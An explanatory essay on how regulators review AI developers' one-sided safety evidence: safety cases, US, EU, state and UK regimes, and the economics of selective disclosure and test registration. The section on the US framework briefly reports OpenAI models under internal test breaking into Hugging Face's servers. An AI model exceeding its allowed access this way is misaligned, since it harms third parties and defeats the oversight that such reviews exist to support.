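# Ex parte review of AI developers' safety cases and the use of sampled audits

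## What is an ex parte review, and what is a safety case?

In an ex parte review, an official decides after hearing only one side. In a glossary entry on Public.Law's *ex parte* page, the US federal courts define the term as a proceeding that one party brings "without notice to or challenge by the other side". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. When a company wants permission to build or sell something dangerous, it writes the safety case, and a regulator decides on it ex parte, with nobody present whose job is to object. Some AI developers now use safety cases to argue that their most capable models are safe, and anyone who relies on those arguments faces an old difficulty with one-sided evidence.

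### Hearing one side

The search warrant is the textbook example of an ex parte review. A police officer swears to some facts and a magistrate reads them, but the person whose home would be searched isn't told, because he might destroy the evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), Jerome Franks alleged that detectives had lied under oath about speaking to two people. The Court thought an ex parte inquiry "likely to be less vigorous" than a contested one, because the magistrate does not know the facts that might contradict the officer and often has to hurry. It attributed this weakness to the one-sided procedure rather than to magistrates' ability, which suggests that a more able reviewer would only partly fix it. The Court also let defendants challenge a warrant afterwards for deliberate or reckless falsehoods, but left the magistrate as the only protection against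 careless mistakes.

An adversarial hearing deals with this by giving someone a motive to look. Sklansky (2009) quotes Justice Scalia's account of it: the judge does not investigate, but decides on the facts and arguments "pro and con adduced by the parties". In an inquisitorial proceeding, the decision-maker gathers evidence too. LSU Law describes a judge who may question witnesses, may be an expert in the subject and may have independent staff to investigate, while the lawyers may not withhold material facts. Pure ex parte review has neither the opponent nor the investigator. (In the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, Congress used "ex parte communication" for off-the-record contacts with officials, such as a private word during a contested case, which is a different matter.)

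Most licensing resembles a warrant application more than a trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (2021), the "vast majority" of US federal agency adjudications do not follow the adversarial, trial-type model. Asimow (2023) writes in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* that agencies make an enormous and uncountable number of decisions without any duty to hold an evidentiary hearing. These include approvals of new drugs, bank charters and pipelines. The same officials often investigate an application and decide it. These proceedings are rarely purely ex parte, since agency staff can ask questions, inspect and run tests, and some agencies hold public hearings. But usually no party has the right to cross-examine the applicant's experts.

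The existing procedural safeguards mostly protect the applicant. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, set out best practices for such decisions in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024). They are notice, reasons, a chance to rebut adverse information, and review by a more senior official. All of these help a company that is refused a licence, but they do much less for the people whom a wrongly granted licence would harm. ACUS comes closest to addressing that risk when it suggests that agencies review samples of their own decisions for quality assurance.

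Drug approvals and bank charters rely on one-sided evidence, yet people take approved medicines and keep their savings in chartered banks, mostly without regret. If one-sided evidence were enough to disqualify a review, very little licensing would be defensible. What conditions make ex parte licensing work where it does, and do they hold for AI?

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The first formal safety cases date from 1965, in the British nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Elsewhere, regulators had usually written design rules and checked that companies followed them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies no reason to think through the safety of a whole system. With a safety case, the company chooses its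 own methods but has to show that the outcome is safe enough. The reviewer starts by presuming that it is not, so the company carries the burden of proof, but the company also chooses most of what the reviewer sees.

Buhl and colleagues proposed using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer would write a safety case before a major decision such as a release, and someone independent would review it. The researchers expected developers to argue in early cases that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Later cases would need other arguments, which nobody yet knew how to support well.

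*Safety cases* (2026), a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, describes a safety case as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are assertions that the company can show to be true, for instance that nuclear fuel contains its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Arguments are the reasoning that connects claims to evidence. Evidence is the facts that support the claims, such as calculations, test results and operating records. High-level claims often depend on lower-level ones. The documents are layered in the same way, with a short overall report at the top and layers of supporting reports and records below it. Someone who reads only the top report sees the claims and the main reasoning but has to take the rest on trust.

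Here is a small invented safety case. A developer wants to sell access to a model called Heron through an online service. One hazard is that a customer might use the model to make a dangerous virus.

- Top claim: offered through this service, Heron does not give an untrained person the help they would need to make a dangerous virus.
- First supporting claim: Heron cannot solve the laboratory problems that stand in such a person's way.
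- Second supporting claim: the testing drew out the best that Heron can do.
- Evidence: Heron, working alone, solved 6 of 50 laboratory problems. The developer had decided beforehand that 15 would be cause for concern.

The argument is that if Heron at its best fails at these problems, it cannot enable a novice to solve them. Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar but fuller "inability argument", in which a system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

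The score means little without the second supporting claim, because a model can do badly either because it lacks the ability or because nobody tried hard to bring the ability out. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for what a leading machine-learning conference should require of its authors, separates the claim that a model lacks a concerning capability under a stated test from the claim that the testing was sufficient to support a release. In Heron's case both are critical claims, meaning that the conclusion fails if either is false.

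### Four faults

Suppose first that the test log shows Heron solving 16 problems. The 6 in the safety case is then false, whether through a typing slip or a lie, and the true score is over the developer's own limit. Anyone who compares the safety case with the log will find the error, provided they get the original log and not the developer's summary of it. If the log showed 7, the safety case would still be wrong, but the error wouldn't matter because the score would be within the limit. In *Franks*, the justices similarly sorted errors by whether the warrant would still be justified without the false passages. The argument in Heron's safety case depends entirely on the score.

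Now suppose the score is right, but the test report the developer cites for its second supporting claim describes a single run with ordinary instructions. The claim may well be true, since specialists may have spent weeks coaxing better answers out of Heron without anyone writing it down. But it is still unsupported, and a checker who opens the cited report will see that. From here on, "misstatement" means a statement that is false or unsupported.

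An omission is harder to catch. Suppose the developer also ran a small trial in which untrained volunteers planned laboratory work, and those who had Heron got noticeably further than those who did not, but the safety case leaves the trial out. Every sentence about the 50 problems can be accurate and properly sourced, and a checker who traces each sentence to its record will never come across the trial. The checker can find it only by comparing the safety case with a full list of the tests the developer ran on Heron, which requires that such a list exists and that the checker has the right to see it.

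The example already contains the fourth fault, which is a bad inference from a true fact. The test measured what Heron could do alone, while the top claim is about what a person could do with Heron's help. Someone who gets a half-right answer can ask again, look things up elsewhere and try it in the lab, so a low score for the model does not establish that the person would fail. Checking the test result against records would not reveal this fault, because every record matches. Finding it takes a reader who knows enough about laboratory work and about how people use these models. The missing trial also helps hide the fault, because it would have exposed the bad inference.

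ONR's list of symptoms of poor safety cases includes similar faults, though ONR does not divide them up like this. Inspectors should worry about a case that does not match the real state of the plant, poorly substantiated claims, a scope that leaves out part of the operation, and a "good news culture" in which the writers play difficulties down or argue them away. A good news culture involves both omission and bad inference, which can be hard to tell apart in practice.

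### Four kinds of check

People use "audit" for several activities. Four of them need separate names because they are used to answer different questions and AI regimes combine them differently.

| Kind of check | Question about Heron | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| External review: people outside the developer assess the reasoning and evidence | Are the claims well supported, and does the top claim follow? | Anything the developer does not hand over |
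| Compliance audit: outsiders check conduct against a law or the developer's own published framework | Did the developer run the tests it had to run, and act on the results? | A bad inference that the framework itself contains |
| Government testing: officials test the model themselves | How does Heron do on the officials' own problems? | Misstatements about anything the tests do not cover |
| Inspection: officials examine records, systems and working practice at the source | What did the developer's staff actually do and record? | A bad inference, unless the inspectors know the science |

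External review is most often confused with compliance audit. A safety framework is a developer's policy for managing risk across all its frontier models, whereas a safety case is about one system. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must both show that the developer kept to its framework and explain why doing so makes the system safe enough. If Heron's developer has a framework that prescribes the 50 problems and the limit of 15, an auditor can truthfully report full compliance even though the bad inference remains. Military aviation had a similar problem. ONR reproduces Charles Haddon-Cave's complaint, from his inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, that safety-case audits tended to look at process rather than substance.

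Government testing and inspection make officials in an ex parte review somewhat like an inquisitorial judge, since they no longer depend entirely on what the applicant chose to submit. A government test produces new evidence about the model. It might show that Heron is more capable than the developer claimed, but not whether the developer knew. An inspector who reads the internal records might find out whether it did, and might also find the volunteer trial.

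A regulator could also restore some of the adversarial challenge that an ex parte review lacks. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator could receive, alongside the developer's safety case, a "risk case" in which a third party argues against it. The aim is to reduce confirmation bias, since a reader who starts from a well-made argument for safety tends to keep finding reasons to agree with it. The third party has a reason to look for weak inferences, but may not have the access needed to find a trial missing from the safety case.

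None of these checkers has time to verify everything. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to judge how relevant and strong the evidence is as a whole, and to "selectively verify" individual pieces, for example by rerunning some of the capability tests. Nuclear inspectors also work selectively. A sampled audit checks some submissions, or some statements within one, against the underlying records. Reviewers, compliance auditors and inspectors can all do this. If a full-length safety case for Heron contained 400 factual statements and an auditor traced 40 of them to their records, the auditor would find the false score only if it was among the 40. Tracing all 400 would be certain to uncover the false score but would not expose the bad inference.

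## Who reviews AI developers' safety evidence today?

Developers can release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or Britain without a licence, but officials see some of the safety evidence. US federal agencies get early access to the model, the EU gets a written report, California gets summaries, and Britain's testers get whatever the developer agrees to share. Most of these reviewers hear mainly from the developer, much as a magistrate considering a warrant hears only from the police officer, but unlike the magistrate they usually have no decision to make.

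### The federal review in the United States

President Trump set up the federal review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, which could come before the public release that news reports usually give as the end point.

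Under the order, the developer hands over the model but is not asked for its own test results or for an argument that the model is safe. Officials who tested Heron this way would get neither the test log nor a full list of the developer's tests. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would provide no evidence about Heron's virus hazard.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it applies to closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The models are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, which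 is sensible because tests of an early version might reveal little about the finished product.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the government has no formal power to block a release through this process. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models. According to the complaint by Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that is suing over the framework, the department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Nobody had used that export-control authority on an AI model before. Mythos 5 came back at first only for unnamed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

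Other releases also slowed down. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) puts the Anthropic shutdown at nineteen days and the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 at two weeks, and suspects that the labs complied because resisting would have been worse for them. All this happened before the framework was complete, so the finished process may work differently. Still, the events of June give developers reason to doubt that access is entirely voluntary.

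### What happened to the testing centre

Until this year the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian unit in the Commerce Department. It tested models before release and published the results. In May it was still expanding, with new testing agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

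A month later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the executive order. The Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are tested, lobbied to preserve CAISI.

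The pause has continued. In November the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head and no published research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some testing material still comes out. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI published in October through a partnership with the centre.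 But a benchmark is a set of questions for testing models, so publishing one does not reveal what the government found when it tested a particular model.

### The dispute over secrecy

On 3 August an official announced that the White House AI framework was complete but declined to describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, so the companies under review had helped to shape the rules (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The fact that materials are unclassified, the official added, "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House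 on still-secret AI framework*).

Protect Democracy filed its lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme, along with similar records about a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

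The government answered on 30 October by withholding all the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, officials told AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials took those names from confidential customer lists, presumably the labs' own, so developers seem to be giving the government customer information as well as the model. The earliest of these records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. By early December the framework was still unpublished, and no court ruling on the withheld records had been reported.

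The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites a cybersecurity information-sharing law, business confidentiality, and the privilege that protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Some of these concerns are credible. A list of trusted partners would tell an attacker which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool, and a developer who knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do badly on them. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly serves to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Cairncross has given a reason to avoid detailed rules of any kind, telling a conference that they could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). That supports making rules easy to change, but officials can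 change published rules too.

The national security exemption that the government cites covers only properly classified information, but in August the official spoke as though the framework was unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or classified only part of it. The government says it cannot release any part separately. A judge could test that claim by reading the seven pages in private, which would itself be an ex parte review.

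Critics object that outsiders cannot hold the process to account. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to do the job and says that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

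The complaint also makes an argument more relevant to one-sided evidence, that independent evaluators are well placed to notice gaps in the government's tests but cannot check for them while the framework is secret. In July, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and published their findings. Without seeing the framework, they cannot know whether it covers that kind of failure.

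De Mooy accepts that officials should review models before release and that their tests may stay classified. She wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as export-control rules have long done for encryption, where the threshold was a key length. Publishing capability thresholds might reveal a little about what worries the government. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take, or what a developer must submit, and outsiders need those facts to judge whether the review is any good.

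### The European Union's model reports

The EU comes closest to having a regulator that reads a safety argument. Its AI Act (2024) requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice (2025). Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report on each such model and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

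In this report the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. The report also covers the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. A reader could see from five transcripts that the testers had given Heron only ordinary instructions, but would have little basis for checking a score, and the developer draws the sample itself.

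The developer must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim version. Officials may therefore start reading after customers already have the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. So if the AI Office thought to ask Heron's developer for every study it ran with human volunteers, it would learn of the missing trial.

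Outsiders have a limited role. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office formal alerts about a model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, but neither has a right to see the developer's full model report. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of these reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California and New York

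Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, most of the evidence about a new model goes to the public. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

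Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of a different set of assessments, which cover the risks from models they use internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The Act does not let the office test a model, demand the records behind a summary or stop a release. An outside expert who read the published report on Heron could object to the bad inference, but neither she nor the office could check the score.

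New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. As first passed, it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version omits this ban. Developers will have to publish frameworks and transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can write further reporting rules, so New York may eventually require more than California does.

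### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain has no law of this kind. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff look for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and try to break the safeguards meant to stop users from reaching them. The developer decides how much access to give and whether to act on the results. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe.

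The institute publishes some findings about named models and gives others only to the developer. The published findings include joint reports with its US counterpart in late 2024 on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Its larger budget probably lets it test more thoroughly than CAISSI, but neither can require a developer to produce internal records.

### Does anyone require a safety case?

None of these laws requires a document called a safety case, and neither does the executive order or, as far as outsiders can tell, the unpublished framework. (The White House's separate AI accord commits its signatories to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).) The EU's model report contains much of what a safety case would, since the developer must justify its conclusion and supply the evidence.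 But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval, and the office receives the report after the developer has already decided to sell the model.

No authority in these jurisdictions appears to have publicly accepted or rejected an AI developer's safety case. The June directive to Anthropic came closest to a rejection, but it was an export-control order about two models, and lifting it was not a finding that Anthropic's safety argument was sound. Without published decisions, developers and their critics cannot learn from past cases how much evidence is enough.

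| Regime | What the developer submits | Can officials test or demand records? | Can they block release? | Who else is heard? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Access to the model; apparently customer lists | Test by agreement; no known power over records | Not under the order; export controls stopped two models in June 2026 | No outside role known | The order, but not the framework or results |
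| EU AI Act and Code | Model report with justification and evidence | Both | No prior approval; can restrict, withdraw or recall | Scientific panel; companies that build on the model | Summaries, where needed |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | Neither | No | The public can report incidents | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Neither; can add reporting rules | No | No formal role in reviewing a model | Much the same as in California |
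| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever access it agrees to give | Test by agreement; cannot demand records | No | No formal role | Some test findings |

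## When can a reviewer rely on evidence from one interested party?

In the early 1980s, economists proved that a self-interested party can end up revealing everything it knows, even if nobody argues against it. Sanford Grossman gave one version of the proof. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave another, about a salesman and a buyer, and thought it would also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. The result helps explain why ex parte licensing can work, but it depends on conditions that AI developers' safety cases only partly meet.

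### How scepticism draws out the evidence

Suppose a test gives every model a safety grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and all five grades are equally likely. The developer of one model, Heron, knows its grade and wants the reviewer to think as well of Heron as possible. The developer can show the reviewer a certificate of the grade or say nothing, but it cannot forge a certificate.

If every developer kept quiet, the reviewer would assume the average grade, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better by showing its certificate. Once those developers do so, the silent ones can only have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 also shows its certificate. That leaves the 1s and 2s, and a developer with a 2 would rather show its grade than have the reviewer assume 1.5. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only at a developer with a 1, which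 has nothing to gain by showing its certificate. The reviewer can work out that developer's grade from its silence.

Milgrom's proof covers a seller with many pieces of data, who can withhold some or describe them vaguely but cannot misreport them. Call the true quality θ, what the seller knows x, and his report r(x). The seller could always have reported everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full truth would:

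E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

But a buyer who understands how the seller chooses his reports will not overestimate quality on average. Averaged over all cases, both sides of the inequality equal the average quality, E[θ]. The right-hand side is never lower than the left, so the two must be equal, and the seller has concealed nothing that matters to the buyer.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a decision-maker may not need to hear from competing parties if it thinks strategically, is well informed about the relevant facts, and knows what the party providing the information wants. The last condition is easy to meet with AI, since a developer that submits a safety case wants to release its model. The reviewer must also be able to verify what the developer submits, know what evidence should exist, and treat missing evidence as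 bad news.

### When the conditions fail

The reviewer has to be able to verify that the evidence is complete as well as accurate. Milgrom points out that his buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". To meet that standard, Heron would have to prove that no other tests took place, which is much harder than proving that a reported score is accurate.

If the developer can also forge its evidence, the proof no longer applies, but the evidence may still be useful. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* presents a model in which evidence is easier or harder to produce depending on how the party has behaved. A developer that spent weeks eliciting answers from Heron can easily hand over its dated working notes, whereas one that did not would have to invent them. Language models have presumably made such forgery easier.

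Next, suppose the reviewer does not know whether the evidence exists. The economist Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985, and *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reviews several later models that build on his. In the grading example, suppose one developer in five has no grade, for innocent reasons. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent, and the reviewer cannot tell them apart from those without grades. The reviewer's best estimate for a silent developer is about 2.08, slightly better than the 2 a developer could disclose, so the unravelling stops there. The developers without grades are also worse off, because their models are average and the reviewer treats them as below average.

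Scepticism can fail too. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The withholders predicted fairly accurately how trusting the receivers would be. Professional reviewers ought to do better, but a reviewer of AI safety cases would get little feedback, since a wrongly approved model might cause no visible harm for years.

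Sellers in real markets often withhold information, even when buyers could treat silence as a sign of low quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until the law required it, and that if disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality will disclose. For AI developers, disclosure can expose trade secrets and create security risks. Even a careful developer therefore has a reason to leave things out, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

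A very long submission causes a different problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he never learns how bad they are.

### One pass out of how many?

A developer can mislead a reviewer a good deal without saying anything false. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe model passes it with probability 0.20. Before seeing any results, the reviewer thinks Heron is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The developer runs the test once and reports a pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Heron is safe becomes

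(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 83%.

The developer could instead run ten independent versions of the test and report only a pass. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one. An unsafe model fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the developer will usually have a pass to report even if the model is unsafe. After a reported pass, the probability that Heron is safe is about 1 / (1 + 0.89), or 53%, hardly higher than before the test.

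| Versions run | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | Probability of safety after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

The reported pass is genuine in every row, and an auditor would find that it matched the log. A reviewer who assumed only one attempt would be 83% confident when the correct figure was 53%.

The ten tests are very informative if the reviewer can see all of them. The probability that Heron is safe would be 93% after seven passes out of ten but only 15% after six, because a safe model rarely fails a test. One pass and nine failures would leave practically no doubt that Heron was unsafe.

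Ten real tests of one model would not be fully independent, since a model that passes one version will probably pass similar ones. If all ten always gave the same result, a selective report would do no harm and the figure would stay at 83%. Most real cases presumably fall between full independence and identical results, so the reviewer needs to know both how many versions there were and how much they differed.

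Hidden testing also creates work for honest applicants. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* describes a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which a party whose research is private may do extra research just to counter suspicion that it is reporting selectively. Cheaper tests may not help. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the party settles on the kind of evidence that is worst for both sides as the cost of testing approaches zero, although in a related model nearly everyone takes the test.

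### Registering tests before running them

The usual remedy is for applicants to register each test before they know the result. Some theory supports this. According to *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed in 2017 that a legal duty to disclose results changes nothing if the reviewer can see which tests a party runs and the party can prove its results. The reviewer would notice a missing result and infer that it was unfavorable.

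Medicine has the best evidence on what registration does. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application. They specify their methods in advance, report the results those methods produced, and submit raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse for themselves. Doctors mostly read journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal record for 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

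The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 appeared as not positive. Someone who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive.

The 11 misleading articles resemble the ten-version example. In each, the outcome the researchers had specified in advance showed no significant effect, so the article led with another outcome that did. Nine left out the original outcome.

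Across all the trials, the average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's record and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs worked, but less well than doctors would have concluded from the journals. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them, but the FDA had the full record in either case.

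From 2005 researchers faced new requirements to list trials in public registries, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals now reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, and the inflation in apparent efficacy had halved from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the newer trials were also about three times as large. Five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, remained unpublished, and the 2022 paper lists no public registry number for any of them.

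A duty to disclose everything can backfire, because an applicant can avoid reporting bad news by not looking for it. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that if information is costly to acquire, mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less of it. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Heron's developer might likewise decide not to run the volunteer trial. A regulator can prevent this by requiring particular tests, if it knows which ones are needed.

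### How the standard of proof changes the tests

Even an applicant that reports everything can choose an easy test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a prosecutor who must by law report the full outcome of his investigation. Everyone knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

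The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still cannot do better with the evidence in front of her, but a stricter standard would help. If she required a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could incriminate only about 3 of the 70 innocent people, and would need an investigation that precise. A developer that designs its own safety tests is in much the same position as the prosecutor, but seeks approval instead of a conviction.

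Economists and political scientists have modelled drug licensing in a similar way. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. In these models the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Firms also want a good reputation with the regulator because they will submit other products later.

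In the previous example, a regulator that wants to be 80% sure a model is safe needs it to pass the test once. To be 95% sure, the regulator needs two passes in a row, and to be 99% sure, it needs three. An unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing once but less than a 1% chance of passing three times in a row, so a developer with private doubts about its model might not apply if three passes are required. But about one safe model in seven would also fail to pass three times in a row.

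All this assumes the regulator sees every attempt. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in the standard models the regulator observes perfectly whether a firm has run a test. If the developer could run tests privately and submit any three passes, an unsafe model would need 15 attempts on average. The stricter requirement would then mostly lead to more hidden testing.

The power to refuse approval also matters because it makes firms finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised to run 85 further studies after approval. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The FDA could still withdraw a drug, but the companies were already selling their products and had less reason to hurry.

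### Competing advocates

If the reviewer cannot meet the conditions on her own, an opponent might make up for what she lacks. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. For example, a reviewer who had never heard of volunteer trials would not need to ask about Heron's trial if a critic knew of it and could raise it.

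*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) gives a reason to prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator. It is hard to observe how thoroughly an investigator has searched, so his reward has to depend on the decision that follows. Suppose he earns a bonus whenever his evidence moves the regulator away from its default position. Strong evidence that Heron is safe would earn him the bonus, but if he then found equally strong evidence that it is dangerous, the two would cancel out, the regulator would return to its default, and he would lose the money. So he has a reason to stop looking after the first discovery, or to hide the second. If one person gains from approval and another from refusal, each has a reason to look for evidence the other would rather not find. The developer already searches for evidence that favors approval, at its own expense.

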